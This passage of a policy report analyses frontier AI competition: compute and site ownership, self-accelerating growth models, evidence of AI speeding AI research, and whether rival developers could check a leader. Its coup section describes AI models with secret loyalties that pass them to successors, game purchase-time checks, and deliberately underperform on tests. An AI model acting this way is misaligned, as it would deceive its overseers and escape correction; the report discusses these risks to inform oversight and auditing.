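| Ten times Grok 4 | 7 weeks | 2.5 years |

A site the size of Horinger would have been more than enough for the final training of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about six months behind the frontier in September. It could also handle a run like Grok 4's, though the run might take longer than estimated if Huawei's chips work less efficiently than their specifications suggest. A run ten times larger would be impractical there. The size of the largest site is therefore better evidence of who can make the next big jump in scale than of who can stay a few months behind.

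A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. In the usual method, each group of chips uses its own share of the data to calculate how every weight should change. The groups average their results before the next step. Chips on one campus can do this quickly, but distant sites need very fast links.

If a model with 2 trillion weights is trained at two sites, and each weight's change takes up two bytes, each site has to send 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits, per step. That takes 3.2 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. If each step's calculations take 20 seconds and stop during the transfer, the sites lose 14 percent of their time. With a link a tenth as fast, they lose 62 percent. Averaging the changes only once every ten steps could cut that loss to 14 percent, but the model might then learn less from each step.

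Companies already build such networks. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets its Fairwater sites in different states train models together. The Atlanta and Wisconsin sites together have 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so counting them as one site would move Microsoft's highest entry in the table from fifth to second.

The site ranking is most misleading for Google, which owns a quarter of the world's AI compute but has only one site in the top ten. Epoch's June list includes 16 campuses under Google's name, some still under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, called Colossus 1 the largest single operating cluster but made an exception for Google because it is good at training across data centres. Google's total compute is therefore a better guide to its training capacity than its largest campus.

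Training over several sites will probably become more common because single sites cannot keep growing at their recent rate. The largest site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would grow from 1,246 megawatts to roughly 4,000 by spring 2028, but the largest plan Epoch has confirmed for that date is 2,263 megawatts, at Fairwater Wisconsin. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach 5 gigawatts, though by September Epoch had found no concrete evidence of this at the main site. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if past trends continued. They expected power to be the main constraint and thought companies might respond by dividing training among several locations.

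Much of the hardware at these sites does not train models. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, used most of its chips for inference in October 2025. The project also spanned three states. Inference and small experiments are much easier to divide across sites than one large training run, because the separate jobs need little communication with each other. A rival that has to run many copies of an existing model to defend itself could therefore use chips almost anywhere.

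Spreading compute over many sites also makes its owner harder to stop. SpaceX powers Colossus 2, the world's largest site, partly with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). An order from officials there, or damage to the turbines, could interrupt much of the site's work. Stopping Google would require action at many campuses at once. An owner whose largest site is modest but who has many chips elsewhere may therefore be more dangerous than the ranking suggests.

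### Developers' moves to own chips

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large stand-alone AI developer that owned most of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered investing in their own compute. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026.

So far, the new chips have mostly gone to other owners. Outside investors funded the $34.5 billion chip deal for Anthropic. An entity called AI XPV Platform owns the TPUs at Lake Mariner in New York State, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026). An owner with no AI lab of its own has less reason than Google or SpaceX to take the chips away from Anthropic, but it could still rent them to someone else after a default.

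OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft mainly by using chips that a wider range of companies own. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that SoftBank will own the hardware at two of the American Stargate sites and Oracle at the others. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips at another site for OpenAI. No single owner could then shut OpenAI down, but OpenAI would depend on a foreign government's continued permission.

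Full ownership would protect a developer from a landlord with competing interests, such as a cloud company with its own AI lab. If the developer bought its chips on credit, a lender could still seize them after missed payments. But unlike such a landlord, the lender would gain nothing from weakening a developer that paid on time.

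## Judging whether a lead could grow beyond catching up

A developer three months behind the leader may have 80 percent of the leader's capability or only 25 percent, depending on how fast the leader is improving. If AI starts to speed up its own development, the leader's advantage can multiply while the gap in months stays the same.

### The same lag on three growth curves

Suppose capability is a quantity that can double, such as the amount of research a developer's AI can do in a day. Suppose also that the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, L months later. The leader's advantage is its capability divided by the follower's.

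With steady exponential growth, where capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months always gives an advantage of 2^(L/D). *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), cites an estimate by Eth and Davidson that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling compute every six months. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and the ratio will be the same in a year if the lead is still three months.

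Eth and Davidson also consider what would happen if AI automated AI research. Software might then double every one or two months. The leader would reach this point first and pull away for three months, until the follower automated its research too. The same three-month lead would then put the leader ahead by a factor of 2.8 to 8, and that factor would stay constant as long as both kept up the faster pace.

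On the third curve, progress never settles at a new pace. Say that each doubling of capability also doubles the amount of research the AI can do. If every doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, it takes just as long, and growth is exponential. If it takes 2.4 times as much, it takes 20 percent longer, and progress slows down. But if it takes no more research than the last one, it takes half as long. Doublings that took six months, three months, six weeks and so on would all fit into a single year. Capability would then follow this curve:

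capability = 1 / (T − t)

Here t is the current date and T is the date on which the formula gives an infinite result. The follower's capability is 1 / (T − t + L), so:

leader's advantage = (T − t + L) / (T − t) = 1 + L / (T − t)

The table compares a three-month lag on this curve with the same lag under steady six-month doublings.

| Time left before T | Advantage, steady growth | Advantage, self-feeding growth | Leader's next doubling, self-feeding growth |
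|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.4 | 1.08 | 18 months |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.25 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 4 | 2 weeks |
| 1 week | 1.4 | 14 | 3 to 4 days |

Even on the self-feeding curve, the follower reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. A backward-looking gap would therefore stay at three months while the advantage rose from 1.25 to 4. A gap in points would widen, which is another reason to report both gaps.

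Capability can't become infinite, so some limit must stop the curve before T. If the leader hits a ceiling m months before T, its advantage peaks at a ratio of 1 + L/m, then falls to 1 over the next L months as the follower climbs to the same ceiling. The height of the ceiling therefore matters as much as the lag. With a three-month lag, the advantage peaks at 3.5 if the ceiling is ten times the leader's capability a year before T, and at 26 if it is a hundred times. In the second case, the last doubling would take less than four days, so the time needed to train a new model would probably flatten the curve before it reached the ceiling.

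Nobody knows how far a software intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement in AI software that needs no extra chips, could go before reaching its limits. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author said the estimates of these limits came mainly from interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. The author accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic accelerations more likely.

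### A model in which leads grow or fade

On these curves the follower always catches up once the leader reaches the ceiling. Sytsma drops the assumption that the follower repeats the leader's progress, and asks when a lead feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model has two economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in deployment (how widely the economy uses AI) and in hardware. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios. When chips are plentiful and any initial head start has ended, two equations decide the outcome:

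yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The number a is negative if ideas spread to the follower, but positive if better AI helps the leader build even better AI faster than ideas spread. The number b measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and c measures how much better technology encourages wider use. The number d is always negative because the follower adopts AI too. The gaps close only if a + d is below zero and a × d is greater than b × c.

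In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But b and c are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is far above the product of a and d, 0.04, so the lead grows. Even without self-improving AI, the leader pulls ahead because use improves its technology and better technology brings more use.

A shortage of chips can stop this growth. In another example, a and d are −0.15, b is 0.2 and c is 0.4, so the lead would grow if chips were plentiful. Once hardware limits deployment, the lead grows only if the leader can buy chips fast enough with its extra income. In this example it can't, and the lead stays bounded.

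Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, with randomly chosen values and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The system tended back towards parity in 20 to 24 percent of runs, whatever the head start. In about half of all runs, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. With quick investment, this share was 46 percent after a 3-month head start and 62 percent after a 24-month one. In the remaining runs the lead also grew, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

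These shares are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which gave about five-eighths of the runs self-reinforcing AI progress. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the rest, so they made up 96 percent of all the runs that reached it. Anyone who doubts that AI progress will reinforce itself should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the headline result suggests. The upper limit of 0.5 is a rough estimate, which assumes that automation speeds up software progress fourfold, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the gain survives the spread of ideas.

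The cause of a lead also affects whether a rival can still respond. Sytsma simulated a package of measures that slowed the leader's technology, learning from deployment and hardware investment, starting when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Starting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent.

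The model is better for identifying what to look for than for predicting when a lead will become permanent. It assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and that the strength of each feedback stays constant. It also leaves out alliances and military action, and treats whole economies as single actors. A developer could escape outside control long before its country was 100 times richer than another, or could still be under outside control after that point.

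### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) arrives at the self-feeding curve by way of economics. If machines can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more workers, who then produce more output. In a world without trade or copying, each country's output would follow this formula, where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant:

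Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

A larger economy reaches its T sooner. Suppose the leader starts twice as large as the follower and its T is ten years away. It will be three times as large after five years and 11 times as large after nine. If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader would stay twice as large. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to accelerate growth much.

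Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves as a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. America and its allies already have that much. Forethought thinks America might pass half alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. It estimates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70 percent, which is roughly the result of raising the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3.

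Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Other countries can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, which would cost them income and require close coordination. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power, or an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, might make the effort. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, but names technology exports as a way to achieve American dominance. Exports would earn income and influence, but also help other countries learn the technology.

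This would be even harder for a single company. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research and then buying most of the world's AI compute. Then it would need more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, worth about $400 trillion, before rivals caught up. Forethought supposes that the company buys $1 trillion of capital nine months before rivals catch up. If this capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion. But Forethought expects capital to double about once a year when AI can do all human work, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion. According to a later note, success is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion has already taken place. Even so, the construction would be visible for months, which would give a government time to intervene.

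The leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by taking something its followers need. Forethought gives the example of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output could claim most of the solar system's resources before others caught up. In the nearer term, a leading developer could buy up chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals' computers. Whether the leader can finish one of these moves before its lead ends then matters more than how long the lead lasts.

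### Chips, experiments and factories as brakes

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, and produces more chips. The software loop could run inside one company on chips it already uses. The other two need factories and equipment, most of which belong to companies such as TSMC and ASML that supply several developers. A lead based on software alone could therefore develop faster, and fewer outsiders would be in a position to object.

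Even software research depends on experiments, and experiments need compute. Suppose a project takes a year, with six months of thinking and coding and six months of waiting for results. AI that thinks and codes instantly would cut the project to six months, only doubling its speed. Adding more AI researchers would just lengthen the queue for the chips. Going faster would require more chips or better-chosen experiments.

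If AI chose experiments well enough to learn as much from half the compute, the six months of waiting would shrink to three, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 2 to 4. The compute bottleneck could therefore ease without any new chips. But some ideas may need a full-size training run to test, however well AI chooses experiments.

Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* models an economy in which machines produce output that pays for more machines. This makes a large takeoff possible, but its size depends on investment, how quickly machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short. In the model, a machine takes over a task once it is cheaper than a person. Countries with low labour costs would therefore probably automate later, and could fall behind even with access to the same AI.

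A bottleneck protects followers only if it slows the leader as much as it slows them. If chips are scarce for everyone, progress stays closer to the steady curve. But a leader with more money can buy a larger share of the chips, and Sytsma finds that this reinvestment can make a shortage hold rivals back. Of the 82 runs that reached a 100-fold gap without self-reinforcing AI progress, 80 did so this way.

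### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University, describes two views of AI's growing role in research. Some observers see it as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The evidence from 2026 doesn't fully match either view.

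Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with about that level of AI involvement rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Decrypt, a news site, reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

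In a Financial Times interview on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's better models and faster releases. He did not claim that the process runs without people. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the work involved, such as helping to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

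The report and the interview are compatible. AI could do a growing share of the research without changing the pace of progress if each advance needs more research than the last, as in the earlier case where every doubling takes twice the effort. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so the interview covers progress that the report could not.

Faster releases are weak evidence of faster progress. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash series, and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But that jump followed a gap of more than seven months, and it let Google catch up with OpenAI rather than take the lead.

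Google also has a financial reason to stress self-improvement, because its parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. In August, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement the core reason for the industry's investment and admitted that AI revenue did not yet support the spending, as 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. The October report is therefore the better evidence for the period it covers, although it also comes from the company.

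Outsiders can use some public records as a check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined the rate of new records in several fields. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had clearly sped up by August. Records in nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, two long-running contests to train small models efficiently, included contributions from AI but showed no comparable change. METR found this puzzling, because a team had reported in January that a simple model improved on the best known result in all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. Leading developers work at a much larger scale, so these contests might not reflect an acceleration inside a company. The contest results do suggest that AI can produce new ideas for training models without raising the overall pace of progress.

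So far, the steady curve fits the public evidence better than the self-feeding one, but that may change soon. Sekhon said the industry was still far from AI that could redesign itself completely, but expected it within a few years. Two other speakers at the same conference, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, expected it in 2027 or 2028.

### How ideas and weights reach followers

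A follower can catch up with fewer resources than the leader needed, because it can avoid many of the leader's failed experiments. For example, when OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more compute to answer a question. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. DeepSeek then copied American training techniques and improved on them to build R1. Research papers also spread methods, and distillation lets a follower train its model on the outputs of the leader's model.

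Staff who change employers can bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which promising ideas failed. This helps most when the new employer has enough compute to use it. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips might know exactly how the leader trained its latest model and still be unable to repeat the work quickly.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a finished model. If the thief needs a month to get it running, a three-month lag falls to one month. On the self-feeding curve, one month before T, that would cut the leader's advantage from 4 to 2. But the thief would fall behind again if the leader had far more chips.

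Leaks limit a follower's lag in months more reliably than they limit the leader's advantage. If every important idea reaches a well-equipped follower within two months, the lag may never grow much beyond two months. But with a two-month lag, the advantage on the self-feeding curve would still rise from 1.2 at twelve months before T to 3 at one month before. The advantage would stay constant only if ideas spread ever faster as the leader sped up.

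A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of Forethought's essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI did the research, because no people would hold the important secrets. The commenter said the leader could prevent leaks by its AI systems more easily than leaks by an entire industry of people, and its better AI would make cyberattacks harder. The commenter thought a head start of years would certainly be enough to outgrow the world, and a head start of months might be, provided nobody attacked the leader or cut off its trade.

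That argument assumes the leader can control its AI systems reliably. It also depends on how long the leader's software advantage lasts. If software reaches its limit within a year or so, followers will soon have equally good AI, and could still catch up if factories and robots take many more years to build. But the present lags arose when people did most of the research and often changed jobs, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly followers could catch up with a leader that has automated its research.

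### Readings to report with a gap in months

A gap in months needs three other readings beside it.

| Reading | What to report | Latest figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | Points the frontier gains in each half-year | About 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 | Each half-year brings clearly more points than the last |
| Research automation | How much faster AI makes whole research projects, and which steps still need people | No significant overall speed-up at Google DeepMind in October 2026 | Whole projects speed up while people do less of the work |
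| Compute share | Each developer's share of compute, and of research compute where known | OpenAI had 28 percent of the five largest American developers' total in December 2025 | The leader has more than all its rivals together |

The rate of progress is the easiest of the three to measure from outside, but it shows the acceleration late. On the self-feeding curve, a doubling that takes six months may look like normal progress. The next doubling takes three months, and when it ends, only three months remain before T. A rival that waited for this second doubling to confirm the acceleration would have no more time before T than the length of its own lag.

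Tracking research automation could give an earlier warning than comparing released models, since AI would probably replace people in the research before the results showed up in those models. The share of code that AI writes is not enough to measure this, because at Google DeepMind it rose steeply without a measured speed-up in research. Developers would need to disclose how long comparable projects take from idea to result.

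The gap between two developers should be judged alongside their compute. On 1 September 2026, Google DeepMind was 4.6 months behind Anthropic on the ECI. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google had about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and progress at the frontier was not visibly accelerating, so it could reasonably hope to catch up with one good model. The same gap would be far more worrying if the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute, or if the leader's research had begun to run without people.

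## Judging whether rivals could and would act

A rival that is close behind the leader and has plenty of chips also needs a useful way to use them and a reason to do so. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Both had a dangerous new ability, but neither had to stop the other from misusing it, because both reported their findings to the US government.

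### Five possible responses

A rival developer or state can respond to a harmful move by building defences, offering the leader's customers another service, exposing the move, advising a government or court, or coercing the leader.

| Response | Capability needed | Compute needed | Warning needed | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build defences | Close to the leader's, especially in cyber skills | Moderate to high | Weeks to years, since people have to install the defences | Cyber lag and share of compute |
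| Offer another service | Good enough for customers to switch | Very high | Weeks to months | Compute use and ownership |
| Expose the move | Enough to recognise and prove it | Low | Any time before the move is complete | Nine-month count |
| Advise a government or court | Enough to judge the leader's claims | Low | Days to months, depending on the institution | Six-month count without linked developers |
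| Coerce the leader | Depends on the method | Low for a supplier, high for a cyberattack | Hours to months | Ownership of chips and sites, count of states |

Defenders need a model almost as good as the leader's if they have to find and fix flaws one at a time. Suppose the leader's AI has found 20 flaws in the software of a power grid, and a rival's AI has a 90 percent chance of finding each of them. The chance that the rival's AI finds all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, and the leader may need only one flaw that it missed. Replacing the whole weak component avoids this problem but takes longer.

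In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also argued that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years. Even a leading developer can respond too late. The day before the warning, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

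A rival that offers an alternative service can use a weaker model, but it needs enough chips to serve the leader's customers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic used less compute for research than OpenAI used to serve its customers. If OpenAI had cut those customers off, Anthropic could not have served them all even by stopping its own research, though Anthropic and Google together probably could have.

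The rival may also restrict the part of its service that people need most. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A state cut off this way might find that a second developer also withholds its best defensive tools.

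Exposing a move takes much less compute, but the rival needs evidence that others can check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts two attacks on cryptography that Anthropic published in July. The attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, broke a weaker version in a few hours, so anyone could run the code and see that it worked. The other, a subtle speed-up of an attack on the widely used cipher AES, was much harder to check. Computer-checked proofs can help with such results, but experts still have to check that they prove the right claim. Evidence that a model has a hidden loyalty would probably also be hard to check.

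Governments and courts need advisers who can tell whether the leader's claims are true. Segal notes that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, so without a rival near the frontier, the leader may be the only one qualified to assess its own claims. Competitors can judge each other fairly, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. But both companies had agreed to the tests, and the models were already on sale. A developer planning a harmful move would be unlikely to let a rival examine its unreleased models.

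The main lawful way for a company to coerce another is to withhold something, such as chips or cloud capacity. A company would commit a crime by hacking the leader or damaging its data centres, though a state might do either.

### Separate discoveries, joint handling

Public-key cryptography lets two computers set up a private connection even if they have never shared a secret. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes an instant, for example, but recovering them from their product can take longer than any attacker could wait. The protection fails if someone finds a much faster way to reverse the calculation.

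In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography now in use. They found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two common public-key methods. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and should also resist quantum computers.

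The separate discoveries are evidence that at least two developers had a similar, dangerous capability. Having more than one such developer protects outsiders, because a secret weakness is less useful to its finder if a rival may find and report it at any time. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of finding and reporting the weakness each month. The chance that it stays secret for six months is 53 percent (0.9⁶) with one rival and 8 percent (0.9²⁴) with four independent rivals.

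But the companies withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether they were days or months apart. It's also unclear from the statement whether both companies found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, each had a potential weapon that the other missed, and the case is much weaker evidence that one developer would expose another's secret.

The case also does not show how many other developers could have made a similar discovery. Google was one of eight companies that backed faster upgrades on 2 December, but that does not mean it had made one. Neither company tried to exploit its findings, so the other never had to stop it. A developer that kept such a discovery to itself would not have published a statement.

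The two companies' joint handling of the December findings is evidence that rivals can coordinate. Anthropic had published its HAWK and AES results in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because they did not affect any systems in use. The December findings did affect systems in use, and publishing the methods would have helped attackers. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the White House promoted the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

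This cooperation protects the public as long as everyone involved wants to fix the weaknesses. The two companies and the government could instead have agreed to keep them secret for spying, and then the second discovery would not have protected outsiders. British officials also confirmed the discovery, so at least one other government knew of it. There is no sign that anyone planned to exploit it.

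Secrecy also made the warnings hard to judge. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a different finding, a theoretical attack on standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) called for immediate upgrades, while a separate government statement denied any immediate and widespread threat. Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was. A rival that exposed a real attack without giving details could cause the same confusion.

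Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the end of June 2027, just under seven months after the statement. They had expected this to take several years. A developer six months behind them could therefore reach the same capability before they finish, and many other organisations will take longer. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, so being able to change algorithms quickly is more important than trusting any one of them.

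Defenders could check this attack by upgrading to new cryptography, but some of the damage would be permanent even if everyone upgraded. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. The upgrade would protect future messages, but nobody could make the copied ones secret again.

### Collusion, authority and motive

For this count, developers collude when they agree not to check one another. Such an agreement is easier to keep among fewer companies. If each company has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping the agreement, two companies will both keep it 64 percent of the time, but six will all keep it only 26 percent of the time. In the twelve weeks of 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers inside the six-month line, a pact between them would have covered everyone in the count, though nothing suggests that they made one.

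The US government encourages the leading companies to cooperate, but mostly asks them to control themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such commitments may make each company safer, but they don't oblige any company to act against another.

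A company that wants to act may lack the authority. It can publish evidence, complain to a regulator or, if its contracts allow, stop supplying the leader, but it needs a government or court to search the leader's servers or order an end to a training run. Its response may therefore depend on whether the leader has official support.

Even a rival with enough authority may prefer to let someone else act. Whoever challenges the leader risks lawsuits, lost contracts and retaliation, while every other rival shares the benefit. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose one rival is enough to stop the leader, and acting costs a quarter of what each rival would lose if nobody acted. A single rival would always act. If there are n rivals and they can't coordinate, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when there is a one-in-four chance that all the others will wait. This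 gives:

chance that nobody acts = (1/4)^(n / (n − 1))

The chance that no rival acts is 6 percent with two rivals and 18 percent with five. Adding rivals can therefore make each one less willing to act, even though more of them are able to. This problem would disappear if they agreed in advance who would respond, so coordination between developers can strengthen a check as well as prevent one.

### Seizing power from inside

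Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize a state even if several AI projects had similar capabilities, though the risk is much higher with a single project. The plotters mainly need an advantage over their own country's institutions, and they may have one even when a rival developer is only weeks behind.

Coups have always needed people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders or warn others. Leaders could remove this obstacle by replacing their staff with AI systems that obeyed only them. A few people could also keep the strongest AI capabilities to themselves, or build AI systems that appeared to serve everyone but were secretly loyal to them.

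Secret loyalties could spread from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive might replace a company's researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually run military equipment. Checks at the time of purchase might come too late, because the earlier models could have worked hard to ensure that their successors would pass those checks.

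Independent developers could help more against some kinds of coup than others.

| Route to a coup | How it works | How an independent developer could help |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI obeys one person even if the orders are illegal | By supplying models that refuse illegal orders, if the military accepts them |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI obeys someone outside the chain of command | By auditing the systems with comparable AI |
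| Hacking | Attackers disable or take over military AI | By supplying different systems that do not share the same flaws |
| Secret build-up of force | AI designs and makes weapons with few people involved | By noticing the build-up and warning others |

Forethought warns that a project far ahead of the others could become the main supplier of AI for military systems and the only one with enough expertise to vet those systems. It recommends that militaries use AI from several independent projects. This would limit the harm a disloyal supplier could do, but might not prevent a coup. If four developers each supplied a quarter of a country's military AI, one could still control a quarter of the force. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

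Power can also become concentrated inside a developer without changing the count, because a company counts as one developer whether thousands of employees can use its best model or only the chief executive can. Forethought points out that executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, and that AI could replace the researchers who now need access for their work. Someone judging the risk of a coup should therefore ask how many people can use each developer's strongest model and who reviews that use.

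Outsiders may not know how strong a developer's internal model is. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies did not have to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A secretly loyal model could also do badly in tests on purpose. Forethought therefore recommends giving auditors access to models' inner workings and training data, and sharing strong capabilities with oversight bodies and several branches of government.

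These scenarios assume AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and some also assume armies that rely heavily on autonomous weapons. After a coup, developers in other countries could help their governments resist the new regime abroad. Undoing what the regime had done at home would be much harder and might require foreign intervention.

### Capability without the chips

Open-weight models give many more people capabilities that are usually several months behind the frontier. Because nobody can recall released weights, a leader can't disarm its opponents by cutting off their access. That also makes a release dangerous if the model can do serious harm.

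However, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that power will depend on AI chips as well as capability. Suppose again that countering a hostile leader takes 100 million H100-equivalent hours. A university with an open model and 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than 11 years. A thousand such universities could finish in just over four days, but only if they could divide the work, share the results and use their chips for nothing else.

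Open models are most useful for responses that need little compute. A water company could check its software for flaws, and an expert witness could test the leading developer's technical claims in court. Open models are less useful for replacing the leading developer's service, since millions of users would need access at once. A count of possible defenders could include organisations with enough chips to run thousands of copies of an open model, but it should be separate from the count of frontier developers.

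### Deterrence by sabotage

A state without a frontier developer may still be able to stop another state's developer by attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. The threat of sabotage should discourage states from trying. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

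*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, breaks the argument into steps, using China and the United States as the example. The first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost all mental tasks, could dominate the others. China would rather risk war than accept American domination, so it would threaten to attack American AI projects. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight, and both countries would hold back.

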